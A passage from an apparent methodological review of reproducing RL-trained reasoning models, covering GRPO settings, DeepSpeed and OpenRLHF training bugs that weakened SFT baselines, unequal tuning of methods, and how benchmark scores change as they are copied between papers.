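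DeepSeek used 600,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 to train its distilled models, but did not release those solutions. Hugging Face built a replacement dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, with about 220,000 problems. It was able to run DeepSeek-R1 to generate new solutions because the model's weights were public. A team rebuilding a model that nobody outside the original group can run doesn't have this option.

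The project also released training scripts and OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained with SFT. Training that model tests whether distillation works with substitute data, but it doesn't test the RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hugging Face labels the repository a work in progress.

An unknown training set also makes testing harder, because nobody can tell which test questions the model has seen. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, had this problem with a public series of checkpoints trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The released code shuffles a large dataset, takes the first 50,000 puzzles and splits them into training and test parts, but Zhou and Li could not reconstruct the split. They treated all 50,000 as seen and removed every match from their own 150 test problems, which left 135. They counted two puzzles as the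 same if they had the same target and the same numbers in any order.

Some of the 15 may have been in the unseen part, so the rule may have discarded good questions, but it can't have kept a question from the training data. Using 10% fewer problems widens the uncertainty by only about 5%. Zhou and Li kept all 150 problems for a model they had trained themselves. They compare checkpoints only within each series, so the unequal test sets don't affect their conclusions.

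### The reward check

If a paper doesn't name the program that checks answers during training, someone retraining the model can use a public one such as Math-Verify, which Limozin and colleagues used for both training and testing. A different checker may accept answers that the original rejected, and the model would then learn to write answers in a different form.

The choice of training problems also affects how reliable the checker's rewards are. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed many of the problems whose answer is "true" or "false", because a model can earn the reward on these with faulty reasoning. Anyone who retrains the model on the same problem sets without this filter will be training on noisier rewards.

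### Algorithm options

Naming GRPO does not fully specify a paper's training algorithm. Compared with DeepSeek's original, Limozin and colleagues' version has no penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model, doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, averages the training loss differently and has a higher upper clipping bound. The clipping bound limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual value of 0.2, the training objective stops improving once a token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Limozin and colleagues used 0.28.

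Published advice on these options conflicts, and Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because of differences in models, data and settings. They tested the options one at a time in a single framework, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Option | Conflicting practice | What Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing advantages by their standard deviation | GRPO divides; a variant called Dr. GRPO does not | Leaving it out helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones |
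| Averaging the loss | GRPO gives each response equal weight; a method called DAPO gives each token equal weight | Equal weight per token was better for the 8B base model, and equal weight per response was usually better for the instruction-tuned one |
| Upper clipping bound | 0.2 traditionally; 0.28 in DAPO | The best value was 0.32 for the instruction-tuned 4B model and 0.28 for the 8B one; raising it did little for base models or harmed them |
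| Ignoring responses that hit the length limit | DAPO ignores them; GRPO does not | This helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and did little with 20,000 |

The first result follows from the formula for the advantage. In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, every advantage is +1 or −1. If 15 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it gives the one wrong response an advantage of −3.9. Easy problems produce many such groups, so rare mistakes dominate the updates. Without the division, the wrong response would have an advantage of −0.94, compared with −0.5 for a wrong response in the evenly split group.

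GRPO and DAPO can therefore each look better than the other, depending on the starting model and the difficulty of the problems. Someone who retrains a baseline with one framework's default settings may weaken it without noticing. Liu and colleagues' rules are a reasonable first guess for Qwen3 models, the only family they tested. Their own method beats GRPO and DAPO in their setup, but that result also comes from a comparison with retrained baselines.

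Different recipes can push a model's behaviour in opposite directions. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often reasoning models write "wait" before rechecking a step. OLMo-3 used the word 1.58 times as often as before after 400 steps of a released RL run, but only 0.81 times as often when they trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe.

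### Responses per question and the training limit

As GRPO learns nothing from a question that every response gets wrong, the number of responses affects which questions count. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses, the chance of at least one correct response is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

If the model answers a hard question correctly with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of getting at least one correct response is 34% with 8 responses and 56% with 16. Halving the number of responses to save money therefore removes many of the hardest questions from training.

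DAPO keeps only questions that have both right and wrong responses, and samples more questions to replace the rest. Reproducing it also requires a rule for when there are too few usable questions. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues often found almost no usable questions early in training on hard logic puzzles. They sampled at most two batches, trained on the second if neither had a usable question, and duplicated responses if there were too few. The paper states these rules, which readers could not infer from the name DAPO.

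The limit on response length during training matters because a truncated response normally earns no reward. In one of Kou and colleagues' experiments, 48.4% of a model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens before RL. After 400 steps, the average response had shrunk from 2,466 to 767 tokens. To check whether this explained their main finding, they repeated the run with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the finding held.

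### Learning rate, steps and the final checkpoint

Liu et al., Wu et al., and Limozin et al. all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a training limit of 8,192 tokens for most of their runs. These values are sensible defaults for models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The learning rate and the number of steps should come from the same paper. Limozin and colleagues normally trained for 500 steps after SFT and averaged 57.0% over six mathematics tests. With a learning rate five times as high, they reached 55.6% in 50 steps. Combining the short schedule with the lower learning rate would leave the baseline badly undertrained. The short schedule also depends on starting from an SFT model, and may not work for RL from a base model.

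Papers often leave out which checkpoint they reported. Zhou and Li chose theirs using a rule that others can repeat. They tested all eight released checkpoints on 300 problems separate from those used for the main results, and took the first that followed the answer format more than 90% of the time as the early checkpoint. For the late one, they took the last in the series.

Kou and colleagues had a different problem with the released OLMo-3 RL model, whose final checkpoint comes after step 1,900 but has no documented step number. They treated it as the last point in the series but did not place it on the step axis, because a guessed position would have changed the slope of the curve. Omitting the position loses only the distance between the last two points. They used a few poorly documented series only as extra checks, never for a headline number.

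### A technique that works on one model and fails on another

Several surprising results about RL came from training Qwen models on mathematics. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments with two models and several types of task in *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026).

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
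| Correct rewards, full problem set | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| One selected problem | 65.2 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 |
| Learning only from wrong answers | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 |

Training on one problem produces most of the full gain for Qwen on mathematics and no gain in the other two columns. Someone who tried it only on Llama would report a failed reproduction, even though the original result holds for Qwen. Wu and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts work when the model can already solve many of the problems given several attempts, which they measure with pass@k.

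Their data mostly support this, with some exceptions. On MATH-500, Llama gained 4.4 points from learning only from wrong answers, compared with 6.1 from ordinary training, although they class this as a poor match between model and task. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% on puzzles with newly defined operations, where they found no sign of leaked questions. On BBH, a set of general reasoning tasks, random rewards lowered Qwen's score from 45.2% to 32.7%, so a good starting score alone does not predict success.

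The Qwen starting score is also low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model on MATH-500, nearly 24 points higher. Part of the gains in the first column may come from the test setup, as with the papers that Chandak and colleagues examined.

### Retraining LUFFY and ReLIFT

Limozin and colleagues mainly studied faults in supervised baselines, but they also retrained two methods that combine RL with worked solutions. LUFFY has the model write seven responses to each question and adds one solution by DeepSeek-R1. ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT on questions that the model fails. The team rebuilt both methods in a recent version of verl, a widely used RL framework, with the original hyperparameters and one training seed each.

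| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, reported | 29.4 | 23.1 | 65.6 | 87.6 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| LUFFY, retrained | 25.0 | 16.9 | 64.2 | 85.2 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 46.3 |
| ReLIFT, reported | 28.3 | 22.9 | 65.1 | 87.9 | – | 57.3 | – |
| ReLIFT, retrained | 25.6 | 21.0 | 63.0 | 86.2 | 41.5 | 55.6 | 48.8 |

Retrained LUFFY scored lower than reported on all six tests, by 3.8 points on average. ReLIFT has no reported Minerva score, but its average over the other five tests fell from 52.3 to 50.3. On three tests outside mathematics, retrained LUFFY was close to its reported average (58.0 against 57.8), while ReLIFT's average fell from 59.5 to 56.2.

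Chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for LUFFY's drop. Limozin and colleagues trained their own models with three seeds, and the six-test average had an SD of only 0.2 to 0.5 points. They argue that their single-seed results are reliable enough because the gaps between methods are much larger. But an SD from three runs is very imprecise, and the true value could be about six times higher, or as much as three points. A gap of 3.8 points between two single runs would then not be unusual. LUFFY may also vary more between seeds than the models they measured.

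The retrained models also differ from the originals because Limozin and colleagues corrected how both methods average the loss over batches of unequal length. They don't report a run without the correction, so it's unclear whether the change raised or lowered the score.

Limozin and colleagues also changed the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier papers used a simplified prompt because LUFFY's developers had found that Llama could not follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it could after proper SFT, and used the full prompt for every model they trained. LUFFY has no separate SFT stage before RL, so the full prompt may have hurt its performance. The retrained version averaged 14.4% over five tests, and its reward barely rose during training. Running it with the simplified prompt as well would show how much the prompt contributed to these results.

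### What a lower retrained score can show

When a retrained model scores below its published figure, the cause may be an unlucky seed, a substituted setting, a mistake in the new code or a different test setup. The original paper may also have reported a lucky run or its best checkpoint. The cause can't be identified from the score alone. The result is still useful because it shows that one group could not reach the published number with the information it had, and others working from the same paper may have the same trouble.

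A successful reproduction is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a faulty copy is much more likely to score too low than to match the published score by accident. The retrainers also usually hope their own method will beat the baseline, so they have much more reason to keep looking for errors in their own model than in a baseline that runs without crashing.

Some causes of a gap between the retrained and published scores are easy to rule out. Running the starting model in the new setup before retraining, and comparing the result with its published score, shows whether the test differs. Retraining with a second or third seed shows how much the score varies by chance. If the original group later releases a checkpoint, running it in the new setup separates the effect of the test from that of the training.

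Printing both the reported and the retrained score makes the comparison safer because readers don't have to decide which is right. Limozin and colleagues' SFT model averaged 52.2%, which is 5.9 points above LUFFY's retrained score and 2.1 above its reported one. Their text gives only the retrained score when making this comparison, but the table has both, so readers can see that the SFT model ranks higher either way. If the model had scored 48%, it would have beaten the retrained score and lost to the reported one, and readers of a table with only the retrained score would not have seen the loss.

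## Faults and weak tuning in retrained baselines

The causes of the low LUFFY and ReLIFT scores remain unknown. LUFFY, ReLIFT and similar methods are called mixed-policy because they train a model on its own responses and on a stronger model's solutions in a single stage. The LUFFY and ReLIFT papers also include a simpler baseline, which does SFT on the solutions first and RL afterwards. Researchers who propose mixed-policy methods usually train this two-stage baseline themselves and report that it does worse. Limozin and colleagues traced its weakness to two software faults and, in one paper, to a very low learning rate.

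### How training software splits a batch

At each training step, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. Averaging the gradient over a batch of many examples makes it less noisy, but a large batch of long solutions may not fit in GPU memory.

The usual way around this is gradient accumulation. The software divides the batch into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each in turn, adds the gradients up and updates the weights once at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* gives the example of a GPU that can hold eight examples at a time. With four accumulation steps, it makes the same update as it would for a batch of 32. For four micro-batches with gradients $g_1$ to $g_4$, the optimizer should receive

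$$g = \frac{1}{4}\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

The optimizer also needs memory: Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, usually with a 32-bit copy of the weight itself. Together these take about 84 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Many groups therefore move the optimizer's data to CPU memory and copy the gradients there from the GPU.

### The DeepSpeed fault

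DeepSpeed is a widely used library for training large models on many GPUs. In its ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 modes, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to a CPU-based optimizer and dropped all later ones instead of adding them, according to DeepSpeed's note on the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. In the example above, the optimizer would have received only $g_1/4$.

The smaller gradient probably did little harm, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so largely cancels a constant factor. Losing the data mattered more. Limozin and colleagues used batches of 64 solutions on 16 GPUs, or four per GPU. If each GPU processed its four solutions one at a time, each update used only 16 of the 64 solutions. Over three passes, with the data reshuffled each time, about 42% of the solutions would never have affected the weights.

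The fault was easy to miss because nothing crashed and the model still improved. It entered DeepSpeed through an attempt to repair the same feature, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which corrected how the software numbered the micro-batches but left it copying only the first gradient. A commenter on that change pointed out the problem, but it was still there in version 0.18.9, which Limozin and colleagues used. They wrote a repair, and DeepSpeed's developers accepted it.

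### The OpenRLHF fault

OpenRLHF is a training framework that can run on top of DeepSpeed. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss measures how badly the model predicts each token of a solution, and the loss for a batch should be the average over all its tokens. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss over the tokens on each GPU, then averaged those averages. This gives the correct loss only if every GPU has the same number of tokens.

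Suppose one GPU has 100 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, and another has 900 tokens with a loss of 0.5. The correct loss is

$$\frac{100 \times 1.0 + 900 \times 0.5}{1{,}000} = 0.55$$

but the average of the two averages is

$$\frac{1.0 + 0.5}{2} = 0.75$$

The gradient has the same error. The 100 tokens on the first GPU make up a tenth of the text but half of the update, so each counts five times as much as it should. Each token on the other GPU counts a little more than half as much as it should. As a result, the model learns too much from batches of short solutions. The faulty loss can also be too low. If the 900 tokens had the higher loss, the faulty figure would still be 0.75, but the correct one would be 0.95.

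The fix divides each GPU's total loss by the number of tokens on all GPUs, then multiplies by the number of GPUs because the software later divides by that number. In the example, the losses on the two GPUs are then 0.2 and 0.9, which average to 0.55.

Other developers already knew about this type of error. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes the same mistake between micro-batches and dates its discovery to 2021. Unsloth and Hugging Face fixed their own software in October 2024. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains how NeMo RL avoids the problem by passing the total number of tokens to the loss function in advance. OpenRLHF still had the fault in version 0.9.10.

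### How much each fault cost

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of both faults by training the same SFT baseline with and without each repair. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, using three training seeds and three passes over the data, or about 2,150 updates. They also trained the baseline in verl, a separately written codebase that uses neither DeepSpeed nor OpenRLHF.

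| Software | DeepSpeed fault | OpenRLHF fault | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | present | present | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | present | repaired | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | repaired | present | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | repaired | repaired | 54.0 |
| verl | – | – | 53.8 |

Repairing both faults added 5.7 points, and the DeepSpeed repair alone added 5.1. The loss repair added 0.8 points when the DeepSpeed fault was present and 0.6 when it was not. The SD between seeds was 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the gain from the loss repair is barely detectable, although it was positive both times. The agreement with verl is the best evidence that the repaired software is correct, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain errors that lower the score by the same amount. In their main results, Limozin and colleagues report 52.2 for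 the corrected SFT model over the six mathematics tests, so the figures in the table should be compared only with one another.

The faults may not fully explain the SFT baseline score in the LUFFY paper. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LUFFY, reported 44.1 for this baseline, four points below the faulty reproduction, with the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes. One possible reason for the lower score is the number of GPUs. Yan and colleagues give their training time as hours on eight GPUs, so each GPU had eight solutions per update. If they also processed these one at a time, the fault would have discarded seven-eighths of each batch rather than three-quarters.

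### Why only the baseline suffered

These faults were in the software used for SFT. Researchers working on mixed-policy methods trained their new models in an RL framework, usually verl, but used a separate program for the SFT baseline. The faults could therefore change the ranking, whereas a fault that weakened every model in a table might have left it unchanged. According to Limozin and colleagues, Yan and colleagues used OpenRLHF for SFT. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), which introduced ReLIFT, used Llama-Factory, which relies on DeepSpeed, as OpenRLHF does.

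The two-stage baseline also scored too low because its RL stage started from the weakened SFT model. RL added 4.1 points to the SFT model's average in the LUFFY paper and 4.8 in the corrected version, so nearly all of the difference in final scores came from the SFT model.

Statistical tests did not reveal the problem. Yan and colleagues mark LUFFY's average as significantly better than the baselines, with a p-value below 0.05. Such a test assesses whether chance could explain the gap between two models as trained, not whether either was trained properly.

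The weak scores then spread to a paper whose authors had not run the faulty software. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, in which the model continues from the opening part of an expert solution. Limozin and colleagues report that the paper took its SFT baselines from the LUFFY paper. The Prefix-RFT paper cites its RL-only baseline, which does well compared with published results, as evidence that its comparisons are solid. RL-only training did not use the faulty code, so this check could not have revealed the problem.

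### The corrected comparison

The table compares the baselines in the LUFFY paper with Limozin and colleagues' versions. The mathematics average covers six tests, and the other average covers three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Baseline | Mathematics, LUFFY paper | Mathematics, corrected | Other tests, LUFFY paper | Other tests, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 52.4 |
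| SFT, then RL | 48.2 | 57.0 | 44.8 | 59.9 |

LUFFY's reported mathematics score of 50.1 is 1.9 points above the two-stage baseline in its own paper but 6.9 points below the corrected baseline. Among the five mixed-policy methods that Limozin and colleagues examined, the best reported score is 53.2, which is 3.8 points below the corrected baseline. It belongs to SRFT, which applies the SFT and RL losses together in one stage.

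Using the rivals' reported scores favored at least LUFFY and ReLIFT, which scored lower when Limozin and colleagues retrained them with only one seed each. The comparison with reported scores does not depend on those retraining runs.

The correction also weakens Yan and colleagues' argument that SFT hurts a model outside mathematics by teaching it to imitate its examples rigidly. LUFFY had led the two-stage baseline by 13 points on non-mathematical tests, but the corrected baseline is about two points ahead of LUFFY's 57.8. Part of the argument may still hold, since corrected SFT without RL scores only 52.4 on these tests, while Yan and colleagues' own RL-only model scored 57.3.

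The two-stage baseline does not lead on the three other tests, where SRFT's reported score of 62.5 is 2.6 points higher. A longer LUFFY run, which Yan and colleagues included to match the baseline's computing time, scored 61.8.

Limozin and colleagues estimate that training takes $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations for LUFFY, $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT and $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ for the 50-step version of the two-stage baseline. The 50-step version also scores higher than both rivals, with a mathematics average of 55.6. The 57.0 score, however, comes from 500 RL steps. By the same method of counting, SFT takes $2.43 \times 10^{19}$ operations and 500 RL steps take about $12 \times 10^{19}$, so the full version needs more than twice as much computing as LUFFY.

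The gap is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five mathematics tests, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7, SFT alone scored 33.9, and HPT, the best mixed-policy method, scored 21.5. HPT uses SFT on questions where every response fails and RL on the rest.

Limozin and colleagues attribute this to Llama rarely solving problems before it has seen worked solutions, which leaves RL little to learn from. The share of training responses that received a reward never exceeded 30% for LUFFY and ReLIFT, but was about 60% for the two-stage model at the start of its RL stage. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap is less certain than for Qwen because the prompts differed. The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used the simplified prompt, while LUFFY was retrained with the full one.

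It is also uncertain how far the faults explain the other papers' baselines. The DeepSpeed fault appears only with gradient accumulation and a CPU-based optimizer. Limozin and colleagues assume that both groups used this setup, but the developers of ReLIFT have not released their exact SFT configuration, and the HPT paper gives no SFT settings. If either group kept the optimizer on the GPU, the DeepSpeed fault would not have affected its baseline.

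They trained only two models, only on mathematics, and did not test whether mixed-policy training would help a model that had already been through proper SFT. None of the criticised papers tested this either, since they present their methods as replacements for the two-stage approach. The corrected results undo the published comparisons, but adding a mixed-policy stage to the two-stage approach could still help.

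### A learning rate ten times lower

Correct software can still produce a weak baseline. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran all its experiments in verl, so the DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF faults did not affect them. But it trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of what Yan and colleagues used, and reported a score of 49.7.

Limozin and colleagues reproduced this baseline with the low learning rate and got 48.3, coincidentally the same score as the faulty OpenRLHF baseline. With their own settings, including a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, they got 53.8. This 5.5-point gain is about as large as the effect of both software faults together. With Adam, the size of each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a model trained at a tenth of the rate for the same number of steps changes much less, and training may end well before it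 has learned all it can from the solutions.

The low rate may have started as a mistake. Fu and colleagues say that they followed the recipe for a public model, but that model's page, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Qwen-7B*, gives a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The other main settings match: three passes over the data and a linear schedule with a 10% warm-up. The reproduction suggests that the low rate was used in training and was not just a misprint, because the reported score of 49.7 is much closer to the 48.3 reproduced with the low rate than to the 53.8 reproduced with the higher one.

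That page would also have been a useful check on other SFT baselines. OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 and 90.6 on MATH-500, while Yan and colleagues' SFT baseline, trained on a filtered part of the same dataset, scored 22.2 and 82.6. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because Hugging Face started from an instruction-tuned model, trained on more problems and allowed a longer context, but a 25-point gap on AIME would have justified a closer look at the baseline. Yan and colleagues' corrected baseline scored 33.6 and 90.0.

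### Why new methods get more tuning

These problems can arise without bad faith. Researchers have more reason to look for errors and better settings in their own method than in a baseline. They run their own method many times and can change a setting after each disappointing score, but they often try the baseline only once.

Suppose that any method's scores vary across reasonable settings with an SD of 2 points. By the formula for the best of several tries, a group that tests ten settings for its own method can expect the best one to score about 3 points above the average setting, while a rival method run once at a reasonable setting can expect only the average. Two equally good methods would then appear about 3 points apart, which is more than LUFFY's original lead over the two-stage baseline. Some settings really are better than others, so this advantage is not just luck, as it was when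 choosing between equally good checkpoints, but it comes from tuning only one of the methods.

The Prefix-RFT paper suggests that a baseline alternating SFT and RL may have done badly because it needs more careful tuning. *MOER* (2026), a later mixed-policy paper, compares its method with LUFFY on a 14-billion-parameter model and reports that LUFFY's training collapsed partway through. The collapse could come from a weakness in LUFFY or from settings that don't suit a larger model. MOER leads by only 1.1 points on average, and LUFFY is ahead on AIME 2025 and Minerva, so modest tuning of LUFFY could change the result.

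### What an equal tuning budget would mean

The most common way to try to make a comparison fair is to give every method the same settings. *AIPO* (2026) uses the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for its new method and five RL baselines, including LUFFY. This rules out some accidental differences, but methods can need different learning rates. If the shared values were chosen while developing the new method, they favour it. Using one prompt format can similarly favour a trained model over its starting model.

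Another approach is to tune one setting and copy the rest. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reran LUFFY with the published learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 500 training steps, but tried three values of the parameter $\gamma$, which controls how strongly the model learns from expert tokens it considers unlikely. The best value was 0.1, the same as in the LUFFY paper. The sweep was worth doing, but it covered a setting that Yan and colleagues had already studied and left out the learning rate, which made a large difference to SRFT's baseline.

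*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reimplements several mixed-policy methods in one codebase and notes that a conservative learning rate may have weakened a competing method's official checkpoint. It also trains LUFFY with eight of the model's own responses per question plus one expert solution, instead of the original seven plus one. Reimplementing the methods and adding a response both reduce the risk that a competing method loses only because it was badly set up. But the retrained model is not quite the published LUFFY, so a table should also include the reported score.

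An equal budget could mean trying the same number of settings for each method or using the same amount of computing, and these can differ greatly. Yan and colleagues' SFT baseline took 192 GPU-hours and LUFFY took 616, so three SFT runs with different learning rates would have used less computing than one LUFFY run. Allowing the same number of tries is simpler, but it doesn't account for the baseline needing less computing per try. Equal computing is the better rule when the question is which method a group with a fixed budget should use.

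Either rule has to count the runs used to design the new method, because most of the tuning happens then. A paper could state how many settings its authors tried for each row and which problems they used to choose among them. Readers could then judge a small lead even if the tuning budgets were unequal.

Reporting results at both shared and individually tuned settings also helps. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) studies whether models with 1.2 billion parameters do better when the same optimizer is used in pretraining and SFT. It gives the SFT results at one shared learning rate, averaged over three runs, and again at the best rate for each combination of optimizers. The overall pattern was the same in both, so the conclusion does not depend on which comparison a reader considers fairer.

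### Checking a baseline in a second framework

Limozin and colleagues recommend that researchers confirm important results in frameworks with independently written code. For an SFT baseline, this takes little compute, at most a few more runs of the model in the table that needs the least. If the two versions' scores differ by more than the variation between seeds, researchers should look for a fault before publishing either score.

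Testers can first run a check that takes much less compute. They process one batch whole, then in micro-batches, and compare the updates, which should match apart from tiny rounding errors. Developers do this with very small models. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a related fault in which the software kept only the last gradient instead of the first. In a three-layer network, the faulty weights differed from the correct ones by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate. After the repair, the largest difference was below 0.00000001.

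The test has to use the same options as the real training run, because each fault appears only with certain combinations of options. The fault that kept only the last gradient appeared only with a CPU-based optimizer, an accumulation setting of one and several gradient calculations per update. DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* repairs another fault, in which the software scaled only one part of a combined gradient. Hugging Face trained OpenR1-Distill-7B with gradient accumulation in DeepSpeed's ZeRO-3 mode, so the fault in ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 would not have affected it. A group that tested only ZeRO-3 could have missed that fault.

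Limozin and colleagues name seven more methods whose SFT baselines may need checking, among them UFT, CHORD and MIFO. The DeepSpeed fault was in general training software, so it could also have affected SFT results unrelated to mixed-policy methods. Checking the framework will not find a poor learning rate, though. SRFT's baseline would probably have scored about the same in any correct framework, and only trying other learning rates could have shown that the baseline was too weak.

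## How scores change as they pass between papers

Most readers see a baseline's score in a paper other than the one that first reported it. One group publishes the score, a second copies it, and a third re-tests the model and gets a different number. Later papers report one number or the other, so the same model can have several published scores on the same test.

### Two models on AIME 2024

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, usually called R1-Distill-1.5B, and Open-RS3 are useful to follow because three groups have published scores for each. Dang and Ngo (2025) trained Open-RS3 from the distilled model with 7,000 examples in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*. The distilled model's first score is the one that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, credits to DeepSeek-AI. The settings for each model's first reported score come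 from a list compiled by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model | Source | Score | Settings | Responses per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | *DeepSeek-R1* | 28.9 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, limit 32,768, harness unknown | 64 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Wang and colleagues | 23.33 | lighteval, the same settings for every model | 1 (7 of 30 correct) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 28.7 | lighteval, settings tuned for each model, limit 32,768 | 10 |
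| Open-RS3 | Dang and Ngo | 46.7 | lighteval, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, limit 32,768 | 32 listed, but 46.7 is 14 of 30 |
| Open-RS3 | Wang and colleagues | 43.33 | lighteval, the same settings for every model | 1 (13 of 30 correct) |
| Open-RS3 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 29.7 | lighteval, settings tuned for each model, limit 32,768 | 10 |

Seed noise can explain all the differences between the distilled model's scores. The two averages agree to within 0.2 points. The single run is 5.4 points lower, but with an SD of 4.8 points, about one run in five would solve seven problems or fewer.

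The Open-RS3 scores are much harder to reconcile. The ten runs had an SD of 4.6 points. Even allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from ten runs, another run would land as far from the average as 43.33 only about once in 50 tries, and as far as 46.7 about once in 150. The 46.7 also looks like the score of a single run, because it matches a whole number of solved problems, and an average over 32 responses per question would do that only about one time in 32.

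Dang and Ngo trained three models and reported the best AIME score in their abstract, which makes it more plausible that their 46.7 was lucky. Picking the best of three doesn't explain the 43.33, because Wang and colleagues tested the finished model afterwards. Wang and colleagues' test setup didn't inflate scores in general either, since their single runs of the other five baselines all scored 0.3 to 8 points below the ten-run averages.

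One possible explanation is a shared seed. Both groups used lighteval, and if both left its seed at the default, their runs were not independent and the same lucky result could appear in both papers. Alternatively, Open-RS3 may do better with the original prompt and sampling settings than with those in the re-test. Ten runs at the original settings, each with a different seed, would distinguish between these explanations.

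The gain from training depends on which scores a reader compares. It is 17.8 points between the two first reports, 20.0 in the single runs and 1.0 in the ten-run averages. A table that took its two rows from different papers could show a gain of anywhere from 0.8 to 23.4 points.

### Copying without the settings

When a paper copies a score from another paper, it usually leaves out the conditions that produced it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists three 1.5-billion-parameter models in one AIME 2024 column: the distilled model at 28.9, GPG-1.5B at 33.3 and DeepScaleR at 43.1. The distilled model's score is an average over 64 responses per question, and DeepScaleR's is an average over 16. GPG-1.5B was also trained with RL from the distilled model, and its score equals exactly 10 of 30 problems, which is consistent with a single run. Its apparent 4.4-point lead over the distilled model is therefore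 little more than one problem, but the column gives readers no reason to trust its score less than the others.

Papers sometimes report the same score but attribute it to different test harnesses. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another, a standard example of how much the harness matters. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 63.7 to HELM, Stanford University's harness, while *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes it to the original evaluation code from Berkeley. Both papers are about reproducibility, and both cite the same 2023 Hugging Face post. Unless both harnesses gave 63.7, one attribution is wrong.

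### Mixing copied and re-run rows

Combining scores from different sources does not always distort a comparison. In the post that introduced DeepScaleR, Luo, Tan and colleagues report 28.8 for the distilled model they started from and 43.1 for their own, a gain of 14.3 points. The survey instead pairs DeepScaleR's 43.1 with DeepSeek's 28.9 for the distilled model, a gain of 14.2. The gains are close because the two setups happened to give the distilled model nearly the same score.

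On MATH-500 they agree less well. Five groups scored the distilled model:

| Source | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 84.9 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 83.9 |
| Luo and colleagues | 82.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 82.6 |
| Hugging Face | 81.6 |

The scores in these five rows span 3.3 points, although repeated runs on this test had an SD of only 0.3. A new model that scored 84.0 would beat four of the rows and lose to the fifth, so an author who copies a baseline can change the result of the comparison by choosing a different source, perhaps without noticing.

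Wang and colleagues give such differences in setup as their reason for re-testing the baselines instead of copying their scores.

### Rounding and percentages

Rounding makes it harder to tell where a score came from. Dang and Ngo write in their abstract that accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 63% to 80%. The 63% could be rounded from the 62.9% that Luo and colleagues report for the distilled model, or it could come from a new single run in which the model solved 25 of 40 problems (62.5%). Wang and colleagues got 62.50% in their own run. One more digit would let readers distinguish between these two sources.

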